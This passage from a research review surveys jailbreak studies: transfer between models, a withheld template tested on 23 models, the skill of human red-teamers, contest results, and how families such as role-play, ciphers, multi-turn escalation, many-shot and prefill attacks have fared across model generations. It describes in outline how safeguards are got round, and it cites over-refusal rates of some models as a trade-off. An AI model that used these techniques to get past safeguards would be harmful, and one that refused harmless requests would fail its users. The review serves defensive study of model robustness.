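DrAttack's average success rate on the targets was less than half its average on the sources, even though its published ratio suggests that it worked much better on the targets. The published figure is apparently an average of the ratios for each pair of models. DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a modest success rate on another model would produce a very large ratio when Claude was the source. Xu and colleagues attribute ratios above 1 to prompts that fail against the well-defended model they were written for but still get past weaker safeguards. This is plausible for individual pairs, but the averages don't show that it is typical.

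The low figure for ciphers fits the capability condition described earlier, since two of the three targets are small models that may not have been able to read them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates a defence that uses transfer to small models as a warning. The same condition limits this defence, because a small model that can't read a cipher won't react to a ciphered prompt that would jailbreak a larger model.

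Other recent tables come from automated attacks:

- *ICON* (2026) replayed prompts that had already jailbroken one model. Those from Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4, while those from GPT-4o succeeded 67.9% of the time on Qwen-Max.
- *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) reports success rates of about 90% in both directions between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 on one set of questions, but 40% from Qwen2.5-Max to OpenAI's o4-mini.
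- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that templates moved much more easily in some directions than in others. They transferred poorly to a model with 120 billion parameters, but size alone didn't explain the pattern.

The *ICON* figures are high partly because the test left out prompts that had failed on the source model. That is a fair way to test whether a working jailbreak also works on other models, but it doesn't show how often the whole method succeeds.

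*PsychJail* provides evidence that attack strategies can transfer between models. Its attacking models learned to persuade one model, then wrote new messages for models they had not trained against. They had some success against all of them, and the paper concludes that training against a more resistant model led to more general strategies.

### One template on 23 models

In September 2026 a safety researcher published results for a single handwritten template on 23 models from seven providers. The researcher had found the template by accident a year earlier during other work, and took two or three hours to get it working reliably on one model. About three days of testing then showed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. The researcher refined the template before the 23-model test, reported it to companies where possible, and withheld the text.

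The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each model received every request both plainly and inside the template. Where possible, the researcher also ran the test with reasoning set to high and with reasoning off or at its minimum. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

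| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 100% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

The DeepSeek models also had success rates of about 100%. Extra reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro resist the jailbreak, and the model seemed to use it to plan a more detailed harmful answer. The Gemini 3 and 3.1 models resisted more often with extra reasoning but remained vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests without it and 19 with it. Kimi K3's written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of cases.

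Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests, usually after noting that the information was already public, but it answered no requests inside the template. Comparing the two shows that the template made the model more cautious, as AIM had done with Llama-3.

The researcher then removed the template's six components one at a time and tested each shortened version on some of the older models, without extra reasoning. Removing one component lowered the success rate by 98 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 points, to 47%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing each of four others had a large effect on one to three models and a smaller effect on the rest, and removing the last made no difference to any of them. The template may therefore have worked widely because it contained something effective against each model, not necessarily because all the models shared one weakness.

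This is the most direct recent evidence on text transfer, but it comes from one author, who ran each test once and relied on one automated judge. The author had a coding agent check that every configuration with reported successes had at least one clear success, but this doesn't verify the percentages. Other researchers can't repeat the test without the template. Even a score of zero on 179 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%, if the requests were a random sample.

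A low score also shows resistance only to this template. Grok 4.5 gave just one partly harmful answer, but FAR.AI's expert-guided search found 385 universal jailbreaks for the same model.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

Models may share weaknesses because their developers trained them on similar text, taught them to refuse in similar ways, or trained one model on another's answers. In an early example of the last case, Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. In Shen's test, the ChatGPT jailbreaks raised Vicuna's overall rate more than they raised the rates of the other three models from outside OpenAI. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and the models' baselines differed.

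The best evidence comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they compared the models' internal activity on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

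For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models and was sometimes good for dissimilar ones, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The requests themselves may explain part of the result, because both models are likely to answer a mild request whichever jailbreak is used.

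Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. With Qwen2.5 14B as the student and Gemma 2 27B as the teacher, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, strong jailbreaks for the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, so copying the teacher's refusals can't explain the change.

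Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in refusal training. The experiment supports a role for shared representations, but it doesn't show where they come from in ordinary models. Similar training data could produce them, and so could training on another model's answers.

Evidence that similar refusal training explains transfer is harder to interpret. *ECHO* (2026), a study of an optimized attack, found that prompts transferred about equally well in both directions between two sizes of Llama 2, and attributed this to shared safety training. But the models also have the same developer and similar pretraining, and either could explain the result.

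### Why they fail to transfer

A provider's filters can stop a prompt that would have worked on the model itself. *ICON* suggests that this explains the lower success rate on Qwen-Max. In the 23-model test, Meta's service blocked all 179 requests to Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning on, whether or not they used the template, while the template almost always worked on Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick. Because the models differ, the filters may not account for the whole gap.

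The template never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, which returned none of the empty replies that the researcher took as a sign of blocking. This suggests instead that refusal training was enough, although a filter could also have replaced a harmful answer with a short written refusal. The large differences between providers in the poetry study are equally hard to attribute to either training or filters.

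Patching can also stop a jailbreak from transferring to later versions of a model. The researcher had found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in late 2025, but Grok models resisted the template much better in later tests. SpaceXAI may have fixed this jailbreak, but nobody has confirmed it. Chu and colleagues saw a similar change when they repeated their attacks every two weeks in early 2024. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in February, the handwritten templates mostly stopped working, while the performance of PAIR, which writes new prompts for each request, remained fairly stable.

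That pattern suggests an update can block known prompts without removing the weakness behind them. Shen's paraphrasing test supports this. Translating the blocked prompts into Chinese and back raised their average success rate on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 10.3% to 34.4%, though it usually took several attempts.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A provider could find out whether filters are responsible by running the same prompts on the same model with its filters on and off. Outsiders usually can't do this, because they see only the final reply. Testing for patches would require at least two templates of similar strength, one disclosed to the provider and one kept secret. If only the disclosed template stopped working on the next version, a patch would be the likely cause, and trying a reworded version of that template would show whether the patch covered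 the strategy or only the original text. If both stopped working, the provider had probably improved its safeguards more generally.

Finding out why jailbreaks transfer between models requires controlled training experiments. Researchers could give copies of one base model different kinds of refusal training, and give the same refusal training to base models pretrained on different text. Refusal training would be the better explanation if jailbreaks transferred mainly between models that shared it, while pretraining data would be the better explanation if they transferred mainly between copies of the same base model.

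To test whether learning from another model helps jailbreaks transfer, researchers could train identical student models on harmless answers from different teachers. If it does, jailbreaks developed on each student should work better on its own teacher than on the others. In all these experiments, researchers would have to measure each model's baseline compliance and test the parts of each template separately.

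## What makes a human jailbreaker effective

Luck, skill and patience all contributed to the template that one researcher tested on 23 models, but it's hard to tell how much each did.

A person who finds jailbreaks that others miss may know more techniques, read refusals better, know more about the subject, be more patient, or have had more tries. Suppose a user asks the password assistant for a story about its password, and it replies that it can't reveal an eight-letter word. A user who knows many techniques might try a cipher next. One who reads the reply carefully might notice that it gave the password's length, and ask for the first letter. One who knows the company might be able to tell whether a password looks real or invented. A patient user might send the same request fifty times, while another might get the password on the first try by luck.

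### Differences between crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 US crowdworkers to get AI assistants to behave badly in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models that predate ChatGPT. The researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness from the most harmful reply in each conversation, as scored by another model. Some workers were clearly more effective than others, and probably not just because they drew easier models, since the researchers assigned the models at random.

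About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, but the number of attacks measures effort more than skill. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which gave them a reason to work fast, and some only changed the words in a template.

The estimates also don't show what the better workers did differently. Workers chose their own topics, and attempts to get help with things like lying or cheating succeeded more often than attempts to get hate speech, so someone who preferred easier topics would look more skilled. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the workers' five-point scale, the agreement coefficient was only 0.32.

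Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that the workers knew enough to judge answers about explosives or drugs. Lacking that knowledge also handicaps an attacker, who can't tell a usable answer from an empty one and so doesn't know whether to stop or try again. The handicap matters more when answers are scored on their content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's filters against universal jailbreaks, includes grading instructions under which an answer should cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list.

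### Beginners and experienced users

Yu and colleagues, who collected the 448 prompts discussed earlier, also studied 92 people trying to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Half rated themselves novices and half experts. Everyone was asked to get the model to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked, but had to start a new conversation each time. The researchers gave them no example jailbreaks, to avoid influencing their ideas.

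The experts generally got more detailed stories and were more likely to succeed several times, while some novices failed completely. Part of the experts' advantage was knowing not to ask for the story directly. Direct requests all failed, and 39 of the 46 novices made them, compared with 11 of the 46 experts.

Experience also narrowed people's ideas. Most of the experts, 41 of them, imitated known jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing names such as DAN, while the novices' prompts were more varied. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect someone from harm, a pretext the researchers hadn't seen in their collection. Every participant who used it got at least one detailed answer.

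The paper concludes that people often succeeded regardless of expertise. Beginners could indeed succeed, but the scores show that experience helped. The task also required no special knowledge, since anyone can judge whether a news story is believable.

Half the people in each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and this made no significant difference. But the study had only 46 people with access and 46 without, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

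One participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to a harmful one. Yu's team tested this briefly, and the model refused partway through. Russinovich and colleagues used a very similar technique, Crescendo, successfully on stronger models. The models and requests differed, but the contrast suggests that knowing a technique isn't enough to carry it out well.

### How practitioners work

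Between December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people active in online discussions of jailbreaks. They included professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and a few did it for a living. Many also worried about what the models might do.

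The interviews produced a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but the participants mostly described choosing among them by intuition. One said much of the skill was making snap judgements about which technique would work. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Several habits made it easier to learn from failures. Some participants wrote the system prompt themselves, including the rule they meant to break, so that they could tell whether an attack had worked. Someone who chose the assistant's password, for example, would know whether the assistant had revealed it. Others started a new session when a conversation had gone off course, much as Scale AI's red-teamers went back to an earlier turn. Some only regenerated the response, which takes persistence rather than skill.

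The participants also borrowed heavily from one another on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and some took care to credit others' ideas. A person's results therefore partly reflect what their community already knows. Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts, although many thought they should.

These interviews are good evidence of how people work but weak evidence of what makes them succeed, because Inie and colleagues deliberately sought out prominent practitioners and had no comparison group of people who had tried and failed. Participants who succeeded by luck may also remember it as good intuition.

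### Practice and luck in contests

*HackAPrompt* was a much larger test of what people can do with practice. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for it. They had to make a model write a set phrase or reveal a hidden key when its instructions told it to do something else, such as translate a sentence. The task resembles the password example, and success required no harmful content. The three models tested are long out of date.

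Entrants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting them. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7% succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted prompts. Much of this gap probably comes from selection rather than improvement, since entrants had good reason to submit prompts that had already worked. The practice prompts were anonymous, so it isn't possible to follow one person's progress.

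Entrants as a group showed signs of learning during the contest. They solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emoji. Prompts became longer at times, probably because entrants had learned to fill the model's context so that it had little room to write anything beyond the phrase. Prompts became shorter near the deadline, when entrants were competing for the points that short prompts earned. Some teams also built software for sharing and testing prompts, so organisation mattered as well as individual skill.

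Differences between jailbreakers show more clearly against harder defences. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% (roughly 74 people) solved the last one, which had defences in several steps. Some of the others may have lacked time or interest rather than ability. Still, 74 is a lot of solvers for a task at the top of the difficulty range.

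Success rates in contests can also depend on the rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with more than 500 participants that tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, but 23.8% succeeded when a detector also screened the input.

A detector that only blocks text can't make a model easier to attack, so the higher rate must come from the people or their submissions. The scoring may explain it, because organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. This encouraged people with a working prompt to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked raised the success rate without showing any new skill at getting past the detector.

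### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also compared the entrants with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new attacks for the search after seeing how earlier ones had done. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations with up to 800 queries each, while at least one entrant succeeded on every combination.

Hundreds of people had tried, however, and the search had only one run at each combination. A large group can succeed without containing anyone especially skilled. If 200 people each have a 2% chance and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

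1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Individual results are therefore more informative. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the automated search, which beat the other two people. The sample is small, and people didn't put equal effort into every task. Still, an automated attacker from 2025 was already in the same range as some committed entrants. It was much weaker than the whole group, whose members could try very different ideas.

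Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the 2026 results described earlier don't show whether they have. FAR.AI compared its expert only with random search, and Franco didn't test people on the same requests as his adaptive search. A fair comparison would give skilled people and a current model the same targets, time and feedback.

### What the organisers ask for

The wording of red-teaming instructions can affect what participants find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others let the attacker define it.

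They then tested the effect in a simulation. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A model wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with PAIR, the automated rewriting method, against five open models. The table shows the average success rates.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
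|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the target | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% one specific harm |

The result for examples is uncertain because there were only five original sets of instructions, and other differences between those with and without examples could explain the gap. The comparison of levels of detail is more reliable because the researchers controlled the level of detail, but its effect varied with the subject and the model. On GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm led to success 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two more detailed versions. The attacker may have chosen milder requests when given broad instructions.

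All the attackers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would respond the same way. But several of the human studies show how the design of an exercise can make a technique rare or absent in the results. The 2022 study gave crowdworkers suggested topics and left the rest open. Their attacks included no requests for harmful code, and the dataset lacked an effective kind of role-play that Anthropic's staff had found. Yu's participants had to start a new conversation for every attempt, so they couldn't use gradual escalation. *HackAPrompt* and the contest run by Nasr's team both rewarded short prompts, which put many-shot attacks at a disadvantage.

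This weakens any ranking of techniques based on what people did in a contest or study. A technique may be rare because it doesn't work, because the rules exclude it, or because few people thought to try it. Even a high success rate may mean only that people used the technique on easy tasks, as may have happened in the Sapienza challenge. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing what instructions participants received. For contests, the prizes and scoring rules matter just as much.

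### Open to anyone, or specialist work

There is good evidence that anyone can jailbreak a weakly defended model. Novices did it in Yu's study, and nearly everyone solved the first task in the 2025 contest. The attacker needs only ordinary language. One person Inie's team interviewed had challenged friends and family to try it as a game.

The evidence that jailbreaking the best-defended models takes specialists is more indirect. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers the next version of the filters, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red-teamers supported by HackerOne, as well as FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States. These acknowledgements show that Anthropic turned to specialists, but not that amateurs would have failed. FAR.AI's expert found no universal jailbreak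 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, so skill made no visible difference on that test. None of these studies tested beginners and specialists against the same well-defended model.

The two views are also partly about different goals. Getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so a beginner might manage the first on a model where even specialists struggle with the second.

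Finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models seems to have become specialist work, but using one may not require expertise. Once a specialist publishes a template, a beginner can copy it without understanding why it works, and can keep using it until the developer blocks it. The practitioners in Inie's study were already seeing developers block methods from week to week.

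## How the families have fared over model generations

Most of the strongest results in earlier sections come from models that have since been replaced. When people say that a jailbreak technique no longer works, they may mean any of three things:

- Old prompts have stopped working: a text that jailbroke last year's model fails on this year's.
- A family has stopped working: new prompts of the same kind fail too.
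- Finding any jailbreak has become harder: an attacker who is free to use every technique needs more skill, time or money.

Suppose a castle steward persona gets a password from one version of an assistant but not from the next. If a bank manager persona still works, only the old prompt has failed. If every persona fails but Morse code works, the whole persona family has failed, but an attacker who knows Morse code is hardly worse off.

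Progress can look different depending on whether a tester measures the share of techniques that work or the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose ten techniques all work on a model until an update blocks nine of them. A tester who tries each one once will see the success rate fall from 100% to 10%. An attacker who tries them in random order used to succeed on the first try and now needs 5.5 tries on average.

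### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two model generations fairly, testers have to choose models of similar size and purpose, give both the same requests, score the answers with the same judge and put equal effort into attacking each. They also need to know how often each model answers the requests without a jailbreak.

Effort is the hardest of these to keep equal. Reusing a fixed set of prompts takes little work but favours the newer model, whose developer may have trained it on those prompts. An adaptive attack avoids this problem but usually relies on an attacking model, and a better attacking model can make the newer target look weaker, as may have happened in Franco's test of Claude Fable 5.1. Testers can instead fix the goal, such as finding one universal jailbreak, and measure how long skilled people take to reach it.

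Few published series meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues describe jailbreak evaluations as fragmented and often lacking standard benchmarks or reproducible protocols, and add that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently when repeated. Providers can also change a commercial model without notice, so two tests of the same named model may be testing different systems.

Confidentiality rules probably also keep some of the best evidence about current models unpublished. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction through programmes that forbid participants to disclose their findings without consent. Anthropic's rule covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

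*MT-JailBench*, the comparison of multi-turn attacks described earlier, comes close to a fair test. With equal limits in place, Crescendo did far worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. Crescendo generates new messages for each conversation, so blocking old prompts can't easily explain the drop.

### Attacks from 2023 on newer models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran the same safety, security and privacy tests on 121 models. Three of the tests use jailbreaks. "Jailbroken" applies techniques from the 2023 paper of that name, another applies the ciphers that Yuan's team devised, and the third is PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted, so higher is safer.

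| Model | "Jailbroken" | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.1 | 71.6 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Grok 3 mini | 68.4 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.7 | 62.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

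The main results list GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5" and Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5". GPT-4o is a full-sized model, so comparing it with GPT-5 mini mixes a change of generation with a change of size. The two Claude models are a better match, since Haiku is the small model in both generations.

These scores are good evidence that old attacks have stopped working on many newer models, but weaker evidence about whole families, because "Jailbroken" combines several families in one score. The team also sent each prompt only once, with random variation switched off, so a persistent attacker might do better.

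The first two scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who can adapt, as the PAIR results show. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash resisted at least 94% of the fixed attacks but no more than 23% of the PAIR attacks. Deniz and colleagues also found that a model's best and worst jailbreak categories differed by 47 points on average, the widest gap in any of the nine areas they studied.

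Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 96% of PAIR attacks, up from 41% for its predecessor. Its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals also rose, from 67 to 82 out of 100, so refusing more of everything doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The new model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on these tests. Across all the models, however, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests.

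The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model resisted almost every attack, but this looks less impressive given that it answered only 43% of harmless requests designed to sound dangerous, compared with 93% for GPT-4o. PAIR also dates from 2023, so developers have had time to train against attacks like it.

Newer models weren't always safer. The average of the three jailbreak scores for Google's open Gemma models fell from 67 for Gemma 2 27B to 48 for Gemma 3 27B, then rose to 74 for Gemma 4 31B.

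### Fixed prompts written by experts

Scale AI's *Fortress* is closer to a test of human-crafted jailbreaks. Experienced red-teamers wrote more than 1,000 single-turn prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, and three AI judges vote on each question. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes", so here lower is safer. A second score is the percentage of similar but harmless requests that the model refuses.

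| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 2.9% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.9 | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7 | 1.6% |

The scores don't improve steadily with each generation. Claude's risk score almost tripled between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while its refusals of harmless requests fell by more than three quarters. Anthropic may have accepted more risk in exchange for a more useful model. Gemini Pro's score rose by about eight points between the two versions.

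Reasoning seems to help on this test. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.1 with its reasoning mode on and 24.4 with it off, a gap larger than the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4 the difference was under three points, which could be chance. The effect of reasoning also varied between models in the 23-model test.

All the models in the table are now out of date. Among 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.5 without reasoning and Meta's Muse Spark scored 20.2. Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about two years earlier, though the older model's low score may be partly due to excessive caution. The prompts are fixed, and half of the original 1,000 or so are public, so the newest scores may partly reflect training on them.

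### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

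The 40-fold rise combines two kinds of progress. The first model took only ten minutes to jailbreak because an attack that was already public still worked on it. That attack had stopped working on the second model, and an expert needed most of a working day to find a new one. The comparison doesn't show how long it would have taken to find a new jailbreak for the first model. It also covers only two models, which the institute doesn't name and which may come from different companies.

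The institute found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was apparently small.

Xander Davies, who leads this work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI. He says his team's methods become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. If so, the hours understate how much the defences have improved, because a 2025 expert had better methods than a 2023 one, and an attacker without those methods would take longer.

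The 2026 results concern cyberattacks instead of biology. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. The biological jailbreak took about as long in 2025, at seven hours, but the domain and the model both differ, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card (its report on its tests of the model) says that the UK AI Security Institute also jailbroke the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. The institute reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. They kept working throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI said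 that it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The index of the institute's blog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no post about these tests.

FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for the same model, but it combined known techniques in fixed prompts, while the institute's experts could develop new attacks and revise them. Both results can be right, because OpenAI may have blocked most publicly known techniques without preventing a specialist from finding a new one. OpenAI also later changed the versions that the institute tested, so the institute's jailbreaks may not have worked on the released model. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

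Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate their searches. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks. That figure doesn't measure how much harder GPT-5.6 is to jailbreak than GPT-5.5.

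### The newest models

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to collect independent tests, since most public data on model safety comes from the developers. It covers models newer than any discussed so far, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. But the success rates reported by iAfrica, which drew on a TechCrunch article, are for problems other than jailbreaking, so they don't measure jailbreak rates. On prompt injection, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

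The tracker's one finding on jailbreaks is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This fits the evidence on persistence and escalation from older models, but the article doesn't name the models or report how much their safeguards weakened.

### The families side by side

The table gives the strongest early result and the most recent useful one for each family. Success rates in the same row generally can't be compared directly, because the requests, judges and numbers of attempts differ.

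| Family | First documented | Strong early result | Latest result | What seems to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, claimed authority and persuasion | Late 2022 (DAN) | Zeng and colleagues, 2024: 92% of requests to GPT-4, with up to 400 tries each | Franco, 2026: 0.4% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, with one rewrite per request in mixed styles | Training against famous personas, and perhaps filters. Plausible professional reasons still work at times |
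| Fiction, hypotheticals and changes of style | Early 2023, in prompts posted online | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024: 88% on GPT-4o, with up to 20 tries each | Bisconti and colleagues, 2026: 71% across 26 models, with no plain baseline | No comparable evidence |
| Encodings, ciphers and low-resource languages | 2023 | Yuan and colleagues, 2023: 72% unsafe replies from GPT-4 with number codes | Deniz and colleagues, 2026: ciphers succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 0.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. No comparable evidence for languages | Training that covers ciphers, filters, or both |
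| Escalation over several turns | 2024 (Crescendo) | Russinovich and colleagues, 2024: 56% of single runs on GPT-4 | *MT-JailBench*, 2026: 18% on GPT-5, against 67% on GPT-4o | Training, filters, or both |
| Many-shot and long-context attacks | 2024 | Anil and colleagues, 2024: 73% on Claude 2.0 for deception, with 205 examples | Many-shot: no comparable evidence on a leading 2026 model. Long reasoning: Zhao and colleagues, 2025: 94% to 100% on four models | Training on long prompts works on a small open model. Its use on leading models is unconfirmed |
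| Prefilled answers and forced formats | 2023 (prefix injection) | Qi and colleagues, 2024: 57% on Llama-2 7B with a 40-token prefill | Struppek and colleagues, 2026: 74% to over 90% on most large recent open models, using the best strategy | Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from several models. Open models show no clear gain |

Only ciphers and escalation have a nearly fair comparison between generations, and both have become much less effective on the models tested. The cipher evidence doesn't cover languages such as Zulu, because all the *aiXamine* tests are in English. The many-shot row has the largest gap, since nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment on a current leading model.

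### Why the success rates fell

The improvement could come from real robustness, from training on known prompts, or from filters that cover only the gravest subjects.

Training on known prompts explains much of why fixed attacks now succeed less often. It fits the contrast between fixed attacks and PAIR on Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, as well as Franco's results on Claude models, where an adaptive search did far better than static templates. But it can't easily account for Crescendo's decline on GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to PAIR, unless the developers trained against the style of these attacks as well as their wording. If they did, and the models now refuse new attacks in the same style, the models have a limited form of robustness.

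Some models now take an expert hours to jailbreak because they have filters. Davies describes a model on which his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. General robustness would have protected against both. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some monitoring systems are designed for a single category of misuse. It also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, since blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

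This difference may also explain why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. A company can truthfully report that its safeguards against biological weapons held up, even if a user has posted a screenshot of the same model writing abuse.

Models can score well on the older attacks without filters, however. *aiXamine* ran the open models locally, so a provider's filters couldn't have intervened. Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still resisted most attacks. Against PAIR, Qwen3.5 resisted 99% and gpt-oss-120b 88%. Training alone can therefore stop many of these attacks, though Qwen3.5 also refused many requests unnecessarily.

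General intelligence seems to matter less than training or filters. The UK AI Security Institute analysed data from a public contest in attacking AI agents and found that models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The contest included attacks on agents as well as harmful requests, so the result may not hold for every kind of jailbreak. The Qwen3.5 models show a similar pattern. Their average jailbreak score rose from 63 at two billion parameters to 99 at four billion, then hardly changed up to 122 billion.

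The most plausible account is therefore mixed. Known prompts have mostly stopped working on well-defended models, and at least two families have weakened on some of these models. Universal jailbreaks have become much harder to find for a few heavily protected subjects, but the evidence for other subjects is much less encouraging.

### Differences between providers

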